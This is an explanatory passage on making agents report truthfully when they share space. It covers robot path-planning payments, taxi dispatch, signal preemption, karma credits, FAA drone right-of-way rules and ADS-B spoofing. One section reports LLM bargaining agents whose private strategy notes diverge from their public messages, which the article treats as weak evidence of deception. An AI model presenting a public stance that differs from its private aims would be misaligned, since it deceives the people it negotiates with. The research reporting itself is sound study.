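Suppose a forklift and a cart, owned by different companies, would collide at a crossing if both took their shortest routes. The forklift can avoid the crossing with a detour of two time steps. The cart has no detour and would have to wait four steps. Each step of delay means a loss of 3 for the forklift and 2 for the cart. The planner should send the forklift around, because the total loss would be 2 × 3 = 6, compared with 4 × 2 = 8 if the cart waited. The forklift gives way even though it loses more per step, because its delay is shorter.

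If the forklift reports a cost of 5 per step, its detour appears to cost 10, so the planner now makes the cart wait. The forklift saves 6 by misreporting, and the cart loses 8 as a result.

With a pivot payment, the forklift has to pay for the cart's loss of 8:

| Forklift's report per step | Plan | Forklift's delay cost | Forklift's payment | Forklift's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | Forklift takes the detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
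| 5 (false) | Cart waits | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The false report now leaves the forklift 2 worse off. When both report truthfully, the cart pays 6 for the forklift's detour and is still better off than if it had waited.

### When the best plan is too hard to find

The pivot payment keeps robots truthful only if the planner finds the plan with the best reported total. Finding that plan can take time that grows exponentially with the number of robots, so practical planners look for a reasonably good one instead. The proof of truthfulness then no longer holds, because a robot might do better by sending a false report that happens to steer the search towards a better plan.

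Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, restore the incentive to report truthfully by having the planner list candidate plans without looking at the robots' reported costs. The planner then picks the plan on that list with the best reported total. The list may omit the best possible plan, but a false report can't change the list. It can only make the planner pick a different plan from it, which leaves the robot no better off after its payment. Economists call such a rule maximal in range.

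Their fastest method makes the list by drawing 100 random priority orders. For each order, the planner gives the first robot its shortest route, the second robot the shortest route that avoids the first, and so on. It then compares the 100 results. Even ten robots can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the 100 orders drawn probably don't include the best one.

The planner also uses the list to calculate payments. For the forklift, it ignores the forklift's costs, looks up the plan that would have been best for the other robots, and charges the forklift the difference between their costs under the chosen plan and under that one. The standard calculation would solve the whole routing problem again for each robot, leaving that robot out.

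Friedrich and colleagues compared this random-order method with two slower ones on four standard maps, with up to 3,000 robots on one of them. One slower method finds the best possible plan, and the other searches a larger set of priority orders. Both ran out of time as the number of robots grew. The random-order method handled far more robots and still produced a better total than the baseline, a single random order without payments. In a test with 1,810 robots, nearly all payments were zero or very small, unlike those of the learned job scheduler.

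The size of the improvement depends on assumptions about the robots. Friedrich and colleagues note that they could make it as large as they liked by having costs vary more. On a three-dimensional version of a Paris map, meant to resemble drone airspace, even the best possible plan was barely better than a random order because the drones had plenty of room to avoid one another. Like the Airbus simulations, this suggests that elaborate rules are worthwhile only where traffic is dense.

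The paper calls its baseline "first-come, first-served" and links it to the EU rule, but the baseline's order is random, so nobody can gain by filing early. The tests therefore don't show how the paper's method compares with first-come, first-served when operators race to file. The proof assumes that robots report their starting points and destinations truthfully, which is reasonable when a false destination would get a robot a useless route.

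The condition that reports must not affect the list is easy to break. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, object that the plan with the best total may leave some robots far worse off than others, so they discard plans whose benefits are too unequal before choosing among the rest. They state that their rule is strategyproof, but they give no proof and do not test the payments. They calculate each robot's benefit from its reported cost, so a robot can change which plans stay on the list by changing its report. Friedrich and colleagues' design prevents this.

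### Robots that can depart from the plan

So far every robot has followed the route it was given. *A Two-stage Mechanism for Prioritized Trajectory Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak, 2025) treats the planner's route as a recommendation. In the first stage, agents report their costs and their constraints, such as the distance they must keep from others, and the planner recommends a route to each. In the second stage, each agent chooses the route it takes and pays the costs that this route imposes on the others, calculated from their reports. The charge is infinite if the route breaks another agent's safety distance. An agent that reported truthfully can do no better than follow the recommendation.

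The problem is harder when the planner gives some agents more weight than others. For instance, it might count a drone's costs more heavily if the drone reports a low battery. The payments must then use the same weights, so when agent i imposes a cost on agent j, its charge is that cost multiplied by the ratio of their weights, wⱼ/wᵢ. This keeps agents truthful if the planner fixes the weights in advance. If the weights depend on reports, an agent that raises its own weight also lowers its charge for the costs it imposes on others.

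Chen and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with six agents, whose weights are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The planner gives more weight to agents with distant destinations or small safety distances. Agent 6 has the lowest weight when it reports truthfully, so it pays 32 times any cost it imposes on agent 1. If it claims a smaller safety distance, it gets the highest weight and pays only half that cost.

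| Agent 6's report | Its weight | Its cost with ordinary payments | Its cost with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Claims a more distant destination | 4 | 15.7 | 169.9 |
| Claims a smaller safety distance | 32 | 1.7 | 162.3 |

The penalty in the last column applies to any agent that leaves its recommended route. It equals the other agents' total reported costs multiplied by the largest possible ratio between two weights, which is 32 here. Agent 6 incurs it because the planner recommends a route that suits its false report, but the agent takes one that suits its real needs.

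The proof assumes that no agent's weight can fall to nearly zero, which a designer can easily arrange. It also assumes that an agent that misreports will always prefer a different route from the recommended one, and so reveal the misreport. Chen and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare in a mathematical sense, since very few cost functions share the same best route. But an exception could arise in an ordinary situation. For example, a drone that exaggerates how low its battery is might get a direct route that it is happy to fly, and so face no penalty.

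The penalty can also apply to honest agents. A drone that reports truthfully and then meets an unexpected obstacle has to leave its recommended route, and the formula penalizes it regardless of the reason. This undermines one purpose of the two-stage design, which is to let agents adjust to local changes.

### Reports that change every period

Batteries drain and vehicles move, so a single report soon goes out of date. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, study a planner that asks every agent for its current state in each period. Their example is a taxi dispatcher who wants to send the best-placed cab to each customer. Only the drivers know their locations, and a driver can win more fares by claiming to be closer to a customer than he is.

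Suppose a trip would earn $17 for a nearby driver but only $12 for a distant one, who burns more fuel to get there. If the distant driver lies about his position to get the trip, he earns $12 instead of nothing. Cavallo and colleagues' first scheme pays every driver, in each period, whatever all the other drivers earn. If the distant driver tells the truth and the nearby driver takes the trip, the distant driver receives $17, so lying would cost him $5. Each driver receives the earnings of the whole fleet, so he wants the dispatcher to have accurate information.

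Under this scheme, a dispatcher with ten drivers pays out 9 × $17 = $153 for a trip that earned $17. Cavallo and colleagues recover the money by charging each driver a fixed amount per period, equal to what the planner expects the other drivers to earn on average. The planner calculates this charge from the starting state, before anyone reports, so no driver can influence it. Payments and charges then cancel out on average, and each driver can expect to keep what he earns from his own trips.

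This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because reporting truthfully is a driver's best policy only if all the other drivers are truthful from then on. Agents that are still learning may not meet this condition, since some could keep sending false reports for a long time.

The planner also needs a correct model of each agent, covering how its state is likely to change after every action and what it earns in every state. It needs every agent's starting state too, and all agents must discount future earnings at the same rate. The only information it lacks is what has happened to each agent since the start.

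Even with all this knowledge, the planner usually can't compute the best plan for many agents, because the number of combined states grows exponentially. Cavallo and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where only one agent acts at a time and the others' states don't change. The planner calculates each agent's Gittins index, a number based on that agent's state alone, and lets the agent with the highest index act. With the right payments, agents report truthfully in equilibrium even though the rule ranks them by their own reports. The method suits computing jobs that wait unchanged for a server, but not hovering drones, whose batteries drain while they wait. In another version for the one-at-a-time case, agents report their initial beliefs about what they will earn, so the planner no longer needs to know the models in advance.

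Agents break even only on average, so an unlucky one may want to leave. In one of Cavallo and colleagues' examples, an agent earns 0.4 per period, receives whatever its partner earns and pays a fixed charge of 0.5. The partner has an even chance of earning 1 in every later period or nothing. If the partner earns nothing, the first agent loses 0.1 per period from then on. The planner can't safely lower the charge to reflect past results, because in general agents could then gain by misreporting to reduce their own charges. It can safely recalculate the charges whenever it knows everyone's state for certain. If all the taxis start each morning from the same depot, for example, the planner can recalculate the charges then, and a driver who did badly yesterday can expect to gain by signing up again today.

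## Road junctions and emergency-vehicle priority

A taxi dispatcher works with the same drivers every day and can compensate or penalize them later. Vehicles at a road junction have usually not encountered each other before, and any rule for ranking them has to work within seconds. The oldest such rule ranks vehicles by status. An ambulance, fire engine or police car on a call goes first, and nobody compares its urgency with that of the cars it overtakes.

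### Green lights on request

Many traffic signals can give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light on request, which traffic engineers call preemption. A transmitter on the vehicle sends the request to a receiver at the junction, and the signal's controller stops the cross traffic and turns the vehicle's light green. The request is in effect a report of the vehicle's status, and a controller that accepts every request will also give a green light to a private driver who has bought a transmitter.

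In the United States, that driver commits a federal offence under section 39 of Title 18. Justia's *Traffic signal preemption transmitters* (2019) lists the penalties as a fine, up to six months in prison, or both for unauthorised use, and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both for knowingly selling a transmitter to someone who doesn't qualify for one. Congress added the section in August 2005, according to GovInfo, the US government's publications site. Lawmakers evidently took the problem seriously, but the law doesn't show how many drivers have used such transmitters.

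The offence doesn't cover people acting for a public agency, or for a company legally authorised to provide services such as firefighting, policing, ambulances, public transport or road maintenance. A driver on an agency's business who requests a green light on a routine trip therefore doesn't commit it, although other rules may forbid the request.

News reports have described people in Moscow hiring ambulances as taxis to get through traffic. These reports are anecdotal and don't show how often this happens, but they suggest a different kind of false claim. A real ambulance used this way has the status it claims, but it isn't responding to an emergency.

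Newer radio systems can have each vehicle digitally sign its request, so that the controller can check whether the sender belongs to an authorised fleet. This would stop an outsider with a bought transmitter, but not a real ambulance on a private errand, because the signature doesn't show whether there is an emergency. An operator could catch that only with an audit, such as by comparing the signal's log with the dispatcher's record of emergency calls. Signals that set their timing from data sent by ordinary vehicles are also vulnerable. Researchers found in 2018 that false data from a single connected vehicle can worsen congestion at a signal.

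### First come, first served for automated vehicles

Junctions without traffic lights could schedule each automated vehicle separately. An approaching vehicle would radio a request, and a roadside computer would reply with a time to cross. According to *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025), such junctions are not yet widely deployed. In most designs, a request with an earlier timestamp generally gets an earlier crossing. The timestamp may be the moment of the request, as with drone flights, or an arrival time that the vehicle reports and could misstate.

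In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018) analyse a junction where two vehicles each report when they want to cross, and the one that reports the earlier time goes first. A vehicle loses out by crossing later than it wanted, but also by crossing earlier, because it has to speed up.

Suppose a van wants to cross a junction at second 10 and can't get there any sooner. A taxi wants to cross at second 11 but could get there several seconds earlier. The second vehicle to cross has to wait until 5 seconds after the first one starts.

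| Taxi's report | Van crosses at | Taxi crosses at | Van's deviation | Taxi's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (true) | 10 | 15 | None | 4 seconds late |
| 9 (false) | 14 | 9 | 4 seconds late | 2 seconds early |

The taxi would rather be 2 seconds early than 4 seconds late, so it gains by claiming that it wants to cross at 9. The van can't respond with an even earlier time, because Sayin and colleagues assume a regulation requiring every vehicle to cross exactly when the computer tells it to. Without that regulation, any driver could claim to be arriving immediately.

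Misreporting can reduce the pair's total inconvenience. If two cars both want to cross at second 10 and both could arrive much sooner, truthful reports send one across at 10 and the other at 15. Each car then has a reason to claim a slightly earlier time than the other, until both report 8 and they cross at 8 and 13. If inconvenience grows with the square of the deviation from the preferred time, the total falls from 0 + 25 = 25 to 4 + 9 = 13. Truthful reports do worse here because the rule never lets a car cross before the time it reports, so the junction stays empty until second 10 and the second car bears the whole delay.

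In Sayin and colleagues' mechanism, each vehicle reports the time it wants to cross and the earliest time it could. The mechanism then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of crossing requests that neither vehicle would want to change on its own. If there are several, it picks the one with the least total inconvenience and submits those requests on the vehicles' behalf. The drivers no longer have to work out how to exaggerate, because the mechanism does it for them. But the taxi still crosses before the van, because the only equilibrium in their case has the taxi going first.

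Sayin and colleagues call the mechanism strategyproof. They rely on the revelation principle, a general result that if a mediator plays an equilibrium on everyone's behalf, nobody has a reason to lie to it. But a car can benefit from misreporting. Suppose one car wants to cross at 10 seconds and another at 12, and both could arrive much earlier. If both tell the truth, they cross at 9 and 14. If the second car claims to want 11, the paper's formulas have the first cross at 8 or 9, with equal chances, and the second at 13 or 14. The second car is then 1 or 2 seconds late instead of always 2.

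The lie works because the mechanism changes both cars' requests to suit the false information. An equilibrium only ensures that neither car can gain by changing its own request while the other's stays the same.

### Paying with future priority

Charging money for priority, as some planners propose for robots, would favour wealthy drivers at a public junction. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) looked for an alternative to payment. They point out that two cars meeting at a junction will probably never meet again, so a self-interested car gains nothing by giving way. Human drivers often let someone in a hurry go first out of politeness, but self-driving cars would need another reason.

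One proposed solution is a credit system called karma. Every car has a balance of credits that it can't buy or sell. When two cars meet, each bids some of its credits, and the higher bidder goes first and pays. In the 2019 version, the winner pays the other car directly, while most later versions distribute the payment across the population. Either way, the total number of credits stays the same.

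The example below simplifies one from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024). Three cars start with 9 credits each and split every payment equally, so a winning bid of 6 returns 2 credits to each car, including the winner. A car loses 5 by waiting if it is urgent and 1 otherwise.

| Encounter | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 9 | 9 |
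| A is urgent and bids 6, B bids 2 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| B is urgent and bids 6, C bids 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| C is urgent and bids 6, A bids 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Every car went first when it was urgent and gave way when it wasn't, and all three balances are back at 9.

Suppose that A isn't urgent when it meets B, but will be urgent when it meets C. B is urgent and bids 6. C isn't urgent but has plenty of credits, so it bids 4. The table compares the outcomes when A bids all its credits against B and when it bids 2.

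| | A bids 9 | A bids 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First encounter | A goes first | B goes first |
| Balances afterwards (A, B, C) | 3, 12, 12 | 11, 5, 11 |
| Second encounter | A can bid at most 3, so C goes first | A bids 6 and goes first |
| A's total loss | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Total loss for all three cars | 10 | 2 |

If A exaggerates, it avoids a loss of 1 today but incurs a loss of 5 tomorrow. A claim of urgency is no longer free of consequences, because the car gives up later priority to make it. Bids still don't reveal urgency exactly, since a sensible bid also depends on the car's balance and its expected future urgency.

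### What the theory guarantees

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, prove that karma has a stationary equilibrium, in which no car can do better by changing only its own bidding and the distribution of balances stays the same as cars win and lose. The proof applies to a very large population in which cars meet at random and future outcomes count somewhat less than present ones.

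An equilibrium can exist without being efficient. The 2022 paper shows efficiency only in computed examples, where the more urgent car nearly always goes first if cars give enough weight to the future. The paper also leaves open whether there is only one equilibrium and whether cars that learn from experience would reach it. The second question matters most for learned agents, because an operator would want to know that their bids will stabilize.

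A later theorem covers efficiency in large populations that share a resource such as the express lanes of a motorway. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* by Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), the standard of efficiency is long-run Nash welfare. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the users' average gains compared with never getting the resource, and all users have equal rights to it, the aim is to maximise the product

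g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ.

A plain sum would favour any user who overstated all its needs tenfold. With a product, the same overstatement multiplies the result for every allocation by ten, so the best allocation stays the same. A user could still try to gain by overstating how often its needs are urgent.

The theorem gives a condition under which the allocation with the highest Nash welfare is also an equilibrium under karma. The condition holds, for instance, when the resource is so scarce that users get it only in their most urgent moments. It can fail when that allocation gives some users more than an equal share, because the others would then gain by claiming to be urgent more often. The theorem also assumes that users are infinitely patient and need to balance their credits only on average, whereas a real car with no credits can't bid.

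With several resources, this kind of equilibrium may not exist. Suppose most drivers compete for the lane at 9 a.m. and a few only want it at 6 a.m., when it costs little. The early drivers receive more credits than they spend, so their balances keep growing and prices for everyone else never settle. One remedy is to stop giving credits to drivers whose balances reach a set maximum.

### An experiment with 400 people

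Elokda and colleagues tested karma on 400 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. Each participant started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed them their own urgency and credit balance, but not their opponent's. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and gave up the credits they bid, which the whole group then shared. Participants earned $9.61 on average, including a bonus that depended on their score.

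Half of the groups had an urgency of 1 or 5 with equal probability. The other half had an urgency of 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the average was 3 in both. Within each half, some groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, while others could bid only nothing or half their balance.

The benchmark was a coin toss, which gives a pair an average of 3 points per round. A planner who always favoured the more urgent player would raise this to 4 points in the first case, because at least one player has an urgency of 5 in three rounds out of four. In the second case, the average would be 4.5 points.

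| | Urgency of 5 half the time | Urgency of 9 a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gain over coin tosses | 33% | 50% |
| Median gain of the ten groups | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Smallest and largest gain of a group | 0.8% and 9.7% | −0.9% and 17.3% |

Karma bidding did better than coin tosses in 19 of the 20 groups, but the typical group got less than a fifth of the possible gain. In theory, players who bid optimally would get nearly all of it. The main mistake was bidding too much in rounds that weren't urgent. Across the experiment, the median bid was 4 in urgent rounds and 3 in the others, so bids only weakly indicated need.

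Practice or training may help a lot. When Elokda and colleagues ran one version of the game with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, the median student gained 36.7%, compared with 12.9% for online participants. The students' median can exceed the 33% limit because that limit applies to the average, and individual results vary around it. Online participants whose bids were off by one credit on average did almost as well as theory predicts, and those who were off by two still got about half the predicted gain.

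The paper reports that 90% of participants did better than under random allocation, but this figure comes from comparing groups. The researchers ranked participants by their results, divided them into tenths and compared each tenth with the same tenth under simulated coin tosses. Nine of the ten groups did better, which doesn't mean that nine in ten people gained from karma. In the third-lowest tenth, the median participant still scored 2.2% less than the average result from coin tosses. The lowest tenth did worse than under coin tosses, mostly because it contained many of the 23 people who had dropped out and whose bids defaulted to zero.

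A simpler rule that gives each player a fixed number of tokens for claiming high urgency might also work. When Elokda and colleagues simulated this rule, players got roughly half of the possible gain even with about half or twice the right number of tokens. That is more than the real participants got with karma, but the simulated players made no mistakes, so the result doesn't show that people would do better with tokens. A fixed supply also suits a fixed number of rounds better than a junction that stays open indefinitely.

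Food banks in the United States already use a similar system. They bid credits called shares for donated food, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the spent shares among them in proportion to the number of people they serve. Elokda and colleagues note that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when donations are scarce. This suggests that organisations can learn to ration credits, though they have more time to decide on a bid than a driver approaching a junction.

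### Who does badly under karma

The system depends on users who care about the future. If nobody does, everyone bids their entire balance every time. When winners transfer their bids directly to losers, all the credits then end up with a single car, and priority among the other cars is chosen at random. When the bids are shared across the population, some turn-taking survives because every car keeps receiving credits. This is the main argument for sharing, although sharing, unlike direct transfer, requires a central account.

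Elokda and colleagues (2022) compute the equilibrium for a more realistic mixed population, in which half the cars are patient and half are short-sighted. The patient cars bid slightly less, build up much larger balances and get priority somewhat more often. A small tax on balances largely removes this advantage. The tax is 0.005 times the square of the balance, so a car with 10 credits is taxed 0.5 credits and a car with 20 is taxed 2. The tax also discourages hoarding, which is a problem when cars value the future as much as the present. Those cars bid a single credit when urgent and nothing otherwise, and many urgent cars have no credits when they need them.

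Kosay and colleagues raise the related concern that artificial currencies may have little value outside the system. Karma only needs value inside it, which it has because drivers can spend it on priority later. But a driver about to leave town has no use for leftover credits and may as well bid them all.

The problem is harder when needs are unequal. In the 2022 paper, ordinary cars are urgent 10% of the time and a second group is urgent more often. The table shows how often each group gets priority under karma, and how often the second group would get it from a planner who knew everyone's true urgency.

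| Size of second group | How often it is urgent | Second group under karma | Ordinary cars under karma | Second group with an all-knowing planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cars | 20% of the time | 47.3% | 50.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% of cars | 50% of the time | 43.6% | 50.7% | 68.0% |
| 50% of cars | 20% of the time | 47.4% | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| 50% of cars | 50% of the time | 46.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% |

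Cars that are urgent more often get priority slightly less often than the rest. Elokda and colleagues see this as a strength, because it stops a car from getting a larger share by always claiming to be urgent, but it also limits cars that really are urgent more often. Elokda and colleagues suggest giving some users more credits where that seems justified, but someone then has to decide who deserves them, which brings back the problem of judging claims. In the extreme case, an ambulance on call would soon run out of credits and wait behind commuters, so junctions that use karma would still need to give emergency vehicles priority by status.

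It is hard to choose a starting balance for new accounts. If a new account starts with no credits, its owner has to give way for a while before earning any priority. If it starts with the average balance of 9, an owner with only 3 credits left gains 6 by abandoning the account and opening another. Owners can also gain by holding several accounts when payments are shared equally. If A's owner in the three-car example added a fourth account and never drove with it, the owner would collect 3 of every 6 credits paid instead of 2. Operators could limit both problems by tying each account to a registered vehicle, though a household with two cars would still collect two shares.

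### Language models that bargain over road space

Under karma, a car communicates only through its bid. Language models can also argue, and *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) tests how they do so. In the paper's simulation, one agent represents all the autonomous vehicles on a road and another represents all the human-driven ones. Both run on Gemma3-12B, a fairly small model from Google. The researchers use the agents to study bargaining between groups and don't expect real cars to negotiate this way.

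The two sides negotiate for up to five rounds. In each round, an agent writes down a private target for its share of the road and a note explaining its strategy, then makes a public bid with a message to the other side. The two sides agree as soon as their public bids add up to no more than the whole road. If they don't agree within five rounds, each side gets a share in proportion to its traffic density. Every round of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 10%.

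The agents reached an agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. They generally agreed more often when at least one side had instructions to seek a fair division than when both had instructions to get as much road as possible. When they failed to agree, the delay reduced the value of both sides' shares. For example, if the autonomous vehicles have three times the density of the human-driven ones, a breakdown gives them 75% of the road. After four rounds of delay, that share is worth 0.75 × 0.9⁴, or about 49%, and the other side's 25% is worth about 16%. Both sides would have done better by agreeing on the same split in the first round. This is true of every breakdown, whatever the densities, so aggressive bidding in those trials benefited neither side.

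The private and public texts often differed in tone. A classifier sorted them into six attitudes, such as acknowledging the other side's point, dismissing it or pushing for a concession, and the two texts matched in only 44.5% of turns. The numbers differed less, and agents often changed their tone without changing their bid. But when an agent dismissed the other side's position in private and acknowledged it in public, it publicly asked for less than its private target in 39.5% of turns.

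These differences are weak evidence of deception. The prompt told the agents that their public bid could differ from their private one and that they should decide strategically what to reveal. A private bid is also a target rather than a fact about need, so a different public bid isn't a misreport in the way that a false arrival time is. The private notes may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The classifier was also the same Gemma model that did the bargaining.

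The agents' bids were a better guide than their tone to whether a negotiation would succeed. In every failed negotiation, at least one agent raised its bid in response to pressure or dismissal, compared with only 2.7% of those that ended in agreement. Some successful negotiations also included hostile messages, but the agents still lowered their bids.

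## Aircraft right of way based on broadcast position

If a delivery drone and a crop-spraying plane are about to collide 300 feet above a field, they have no time to bargain, so a standing rule has to determine which gives way. Advance reservations can keep drones apart, but they don't help with a plane whose pilot never filed one. For decades, the US rule for aircraft in flight has mainly given right of way to the less manoeuvrable aircraft, so a powered plane keeps clear of a balloon. The balloonist doesn't have to report anything, because other pilots can see the balloon. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed that right of way between drones and crewed aircraft should often depend on whether the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position.

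Most such broadcasts use Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft determines its position, usually by satellite navigation, and transmits it by radio about once a second, along with its speed and an identity code. Controllers, other aircraft and flight-tracking websites can receive the messages. But the messages carry no digital signature or other proof of origin, so a receiver needs radar, a camera or another independent source to check them.

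Since January 2020, US aircraft have needed ADS-B transmitters around the largest airports, above 10,000 feet, and in some other airspace, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Renews Paperwork for Planes’ Location-Sharing Safety System*. Pilots can still fly without one in much of the low airspace that drone companies want to use.

### Who would give way to whom

The proposal would add a Part 108 to the federal aviation regulations for drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly beyond their operator's sight. These drones would have "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) restates these exceptions in the Federal Register. One exception covers crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, and the other three cover particular places and phases of flight.

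| Where the crewed aircraft is | If it broadcasts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| In Class B or C airspace, around busy airports | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Over the most densely populated areas | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Anywhere else | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |

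The broadcast therefore changes the outcome only in the last row, but that row includes most farmland, forest and open water.

The FAA considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided that it would cost pilots too much. Instead, it plans to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter, which it calls an electronic conspicuity device. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* quotes the FAA as saying that pilots could use the device "solely to retain right-of-way" over these drones. In effect, the proposal gives pilots a reason to broadcast instead of requiring them to.

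In Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas, drones would have to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The FAA's summary includes no such requirement around small airports elsewhere, although drones would have to yield to non-broadcasting aircraft taking off or landing there. A drone could therefore have to yield to a plane it has no way to detect.

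### The dispute over who pays

The FAA and the drone industry want routine long-distance drone flights for purposes such as delivering medicine and surveying crops. Operators currently need a waiver or exemption for such flights, and *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, argues that this system has kept the industry from growing. Drones also can't avoid aircraft they can't detect, and the industry has struggled to develop affordable sensors for finding aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The industry would prefer that every aircraft broadcast.

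Pilots' groups mostly support broadcasting but don't want right of way to depend on it. The largest, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, represents about 300,000 people. In its comments on the proposal, AOPA (2025) objects that drones would gain priority over aircraft that are much less able to get out of the way. Many drones can stop and hover or abruptly change direction, while a balloon can do neither. At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and so can't carry a standard ADS-B transmitter. The cheap portable device is meant to fill this gap, but AIN's *FAA’s BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) reports that balloon pilots complained that the FAA was relying on technology that "does not yet exist".

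AOPA also doubts that a pilot could give way to a small drone. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled how often pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports would spot one. The probability was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those that hobbyists fly. Part 108 drones could be much bigger and easier to see, so these figures don't apply to all of them. But a duty to give way to something the pilot never sees can't prevent a collision, and mainly determines who is at fault afterwards.

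Pilots might not know which rule applied to them. Population categories don't follow landmarks, so a pilot could lose right of way by crossing a boundary invisible from the cockpit. AOPA also asks when a departure ends, since a plane that isn't broadcasting would have priority while taking off and lose it at some undefined point in the climb. AOPA reads the proposal as giving drones priority even over aircraft that broadcast when they are close to structures. According to General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association adds that ultralights must already avoid all other aircraft, including drones, and that they received little consideration in the proposal.

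AOPA's alternative is to keep the manoeuvrability rule and require drones to detect every crewed aircraft in all airspace, with broadcasts as one of several protections. This would protect pilots who can't broadcast, but it depends on sensors that other commenters called prohibitively expensive and unproven. AOPA replies that crewed aviation has paid for plenty of expensive equipment and that newcomers should do the same. The National Business Aviation Association, whose position was closer to the drone industry's, argued that the FAA wouldn't need to change the right-of-way rules if every aircraft shared its position, according to DroneXL's *Business Aviation Group Pushes FAA for Universal Electronic Conspicuity* (2025).

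The FAA counted roughly 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way. On 28 January 2026, the agency reopened the comment period for 14 days, mostly to ask about the transmitters. It asked which portable devices already exist, how soon others could reach the market, whether they can warn a pilot when they stop working and whether they can keep the user anonymous. The last two questions matter for any rule that relies on self-reports. If a device fails without warning, the pilot can lose right of way unknowingly, and anonymity would make a false signal harder to trace to its sender.

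The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which examines major regulations for the White House, has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline. The right-of-way provisions may have changed during the review.

### What the proposal rewards

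At the hospital door, a robot could improve its rank by reporting a higher number. A pilot under Part 108 would gain priority just by broadcasting, and exaggerating would not raise that priority. A false position would also endanger the pilot, because the drone would avoid the wrong place. The pilot and the drone operator both want to avoid a collision, so the theory of cheap talk predicts honest reports.

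Their interests differ on whether to broadcast at all. A pilot may stay silent because a transmitter costs money, adds weight or makes flights easy to track, and the proposal gives silence a further disadvantage. This should persuade some pilots to buy a device. Low airspace would then be safer whatever the law said about priority, because a drone that receives the signal can avoid the plane. But a balloonist who has no suitable device to buy can't respond to the incentive.

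A pilot who broadcasts to gain right of way may still not be protected. AOPA points out that ADS-B is less reliable at low altitude, where terrain and buildings can block the signal to ground stations. The portable devices, as currently proposed, would transmit only to other aircraft, not to ground stations. Yet the proposal doesn't explicitly require drones to carry a receiver, and some have suggested that drone operators could rely on data from the ground. In that case, a drone could receive nothing from a pilot who was broadcasting correctly and had the legal right of way.

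An ADS-B message can be false in several ways, although the proposal treats broadcasts as verifiable information. An operator can falsify an aircraft's identity or position. An outsider can send a signal for an aircraft that isn't there. Interference with satellite navigation can also cause an aircraft to broadcast the wrong position unintentionally. Changing the sender's incentives would not prevent this last kind of misreport, because the aircraft needs a second way to find its position.

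Drones can't solve the problem of false signals by ignoring doubtful ones. Suppose a drone's software estimates a 1% chance that a signal comes from a real plane. If giving way causes a loss of 1 unit through delay and a collision causes a loss of 10,000, ignoring the signal has an expected loss of up to 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the drone should give way even though the signal is probably false. A mistaken detour usually does little harm, so acting on unchecked signals makes sense on safety grounds. But it also lets false signals take priority over real traffic, and an outsider who sends one has no flight of their own to put at risk. Only an independent check on the signal reduces this vulnerability without making collisions more likely.

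### False identities and false alarms

The best-documented recent case of an aircraft misreporting its identity involves a Chinese military drone. From August 2025 to February 2026, it made at least 23 flights while broadcasting identity codes that belong to other aircraft, according to a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. Most of the flights were over the South China Sea. On the tracking site Flightradar24, the drone usually appeared as a sanctioned Belarusian airline's cargo plane, and at other times as a British Typhoon fighter or a North Korean passenger jet. On one flight in August, it appeared first as the Typhoon, switched identity three more times within about 20 minutes and landed as the Belarusian plane.

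On 18 November, the real Belarusian plane took off for Tehran while the drone was flying under the same identity. A spokesman for Flightradar24 said the flight patterns and the choice of codes didn't look like a programming mistake. There is no official finding. China's defence ministry didn't answer Reuters' questions, and the International Civil Aviation Organization declined to comment on a specific country. Analysts thought the false identities were unlikely to fully deceive air traffic controllers or military radar, but could cause confusion in a conflict.

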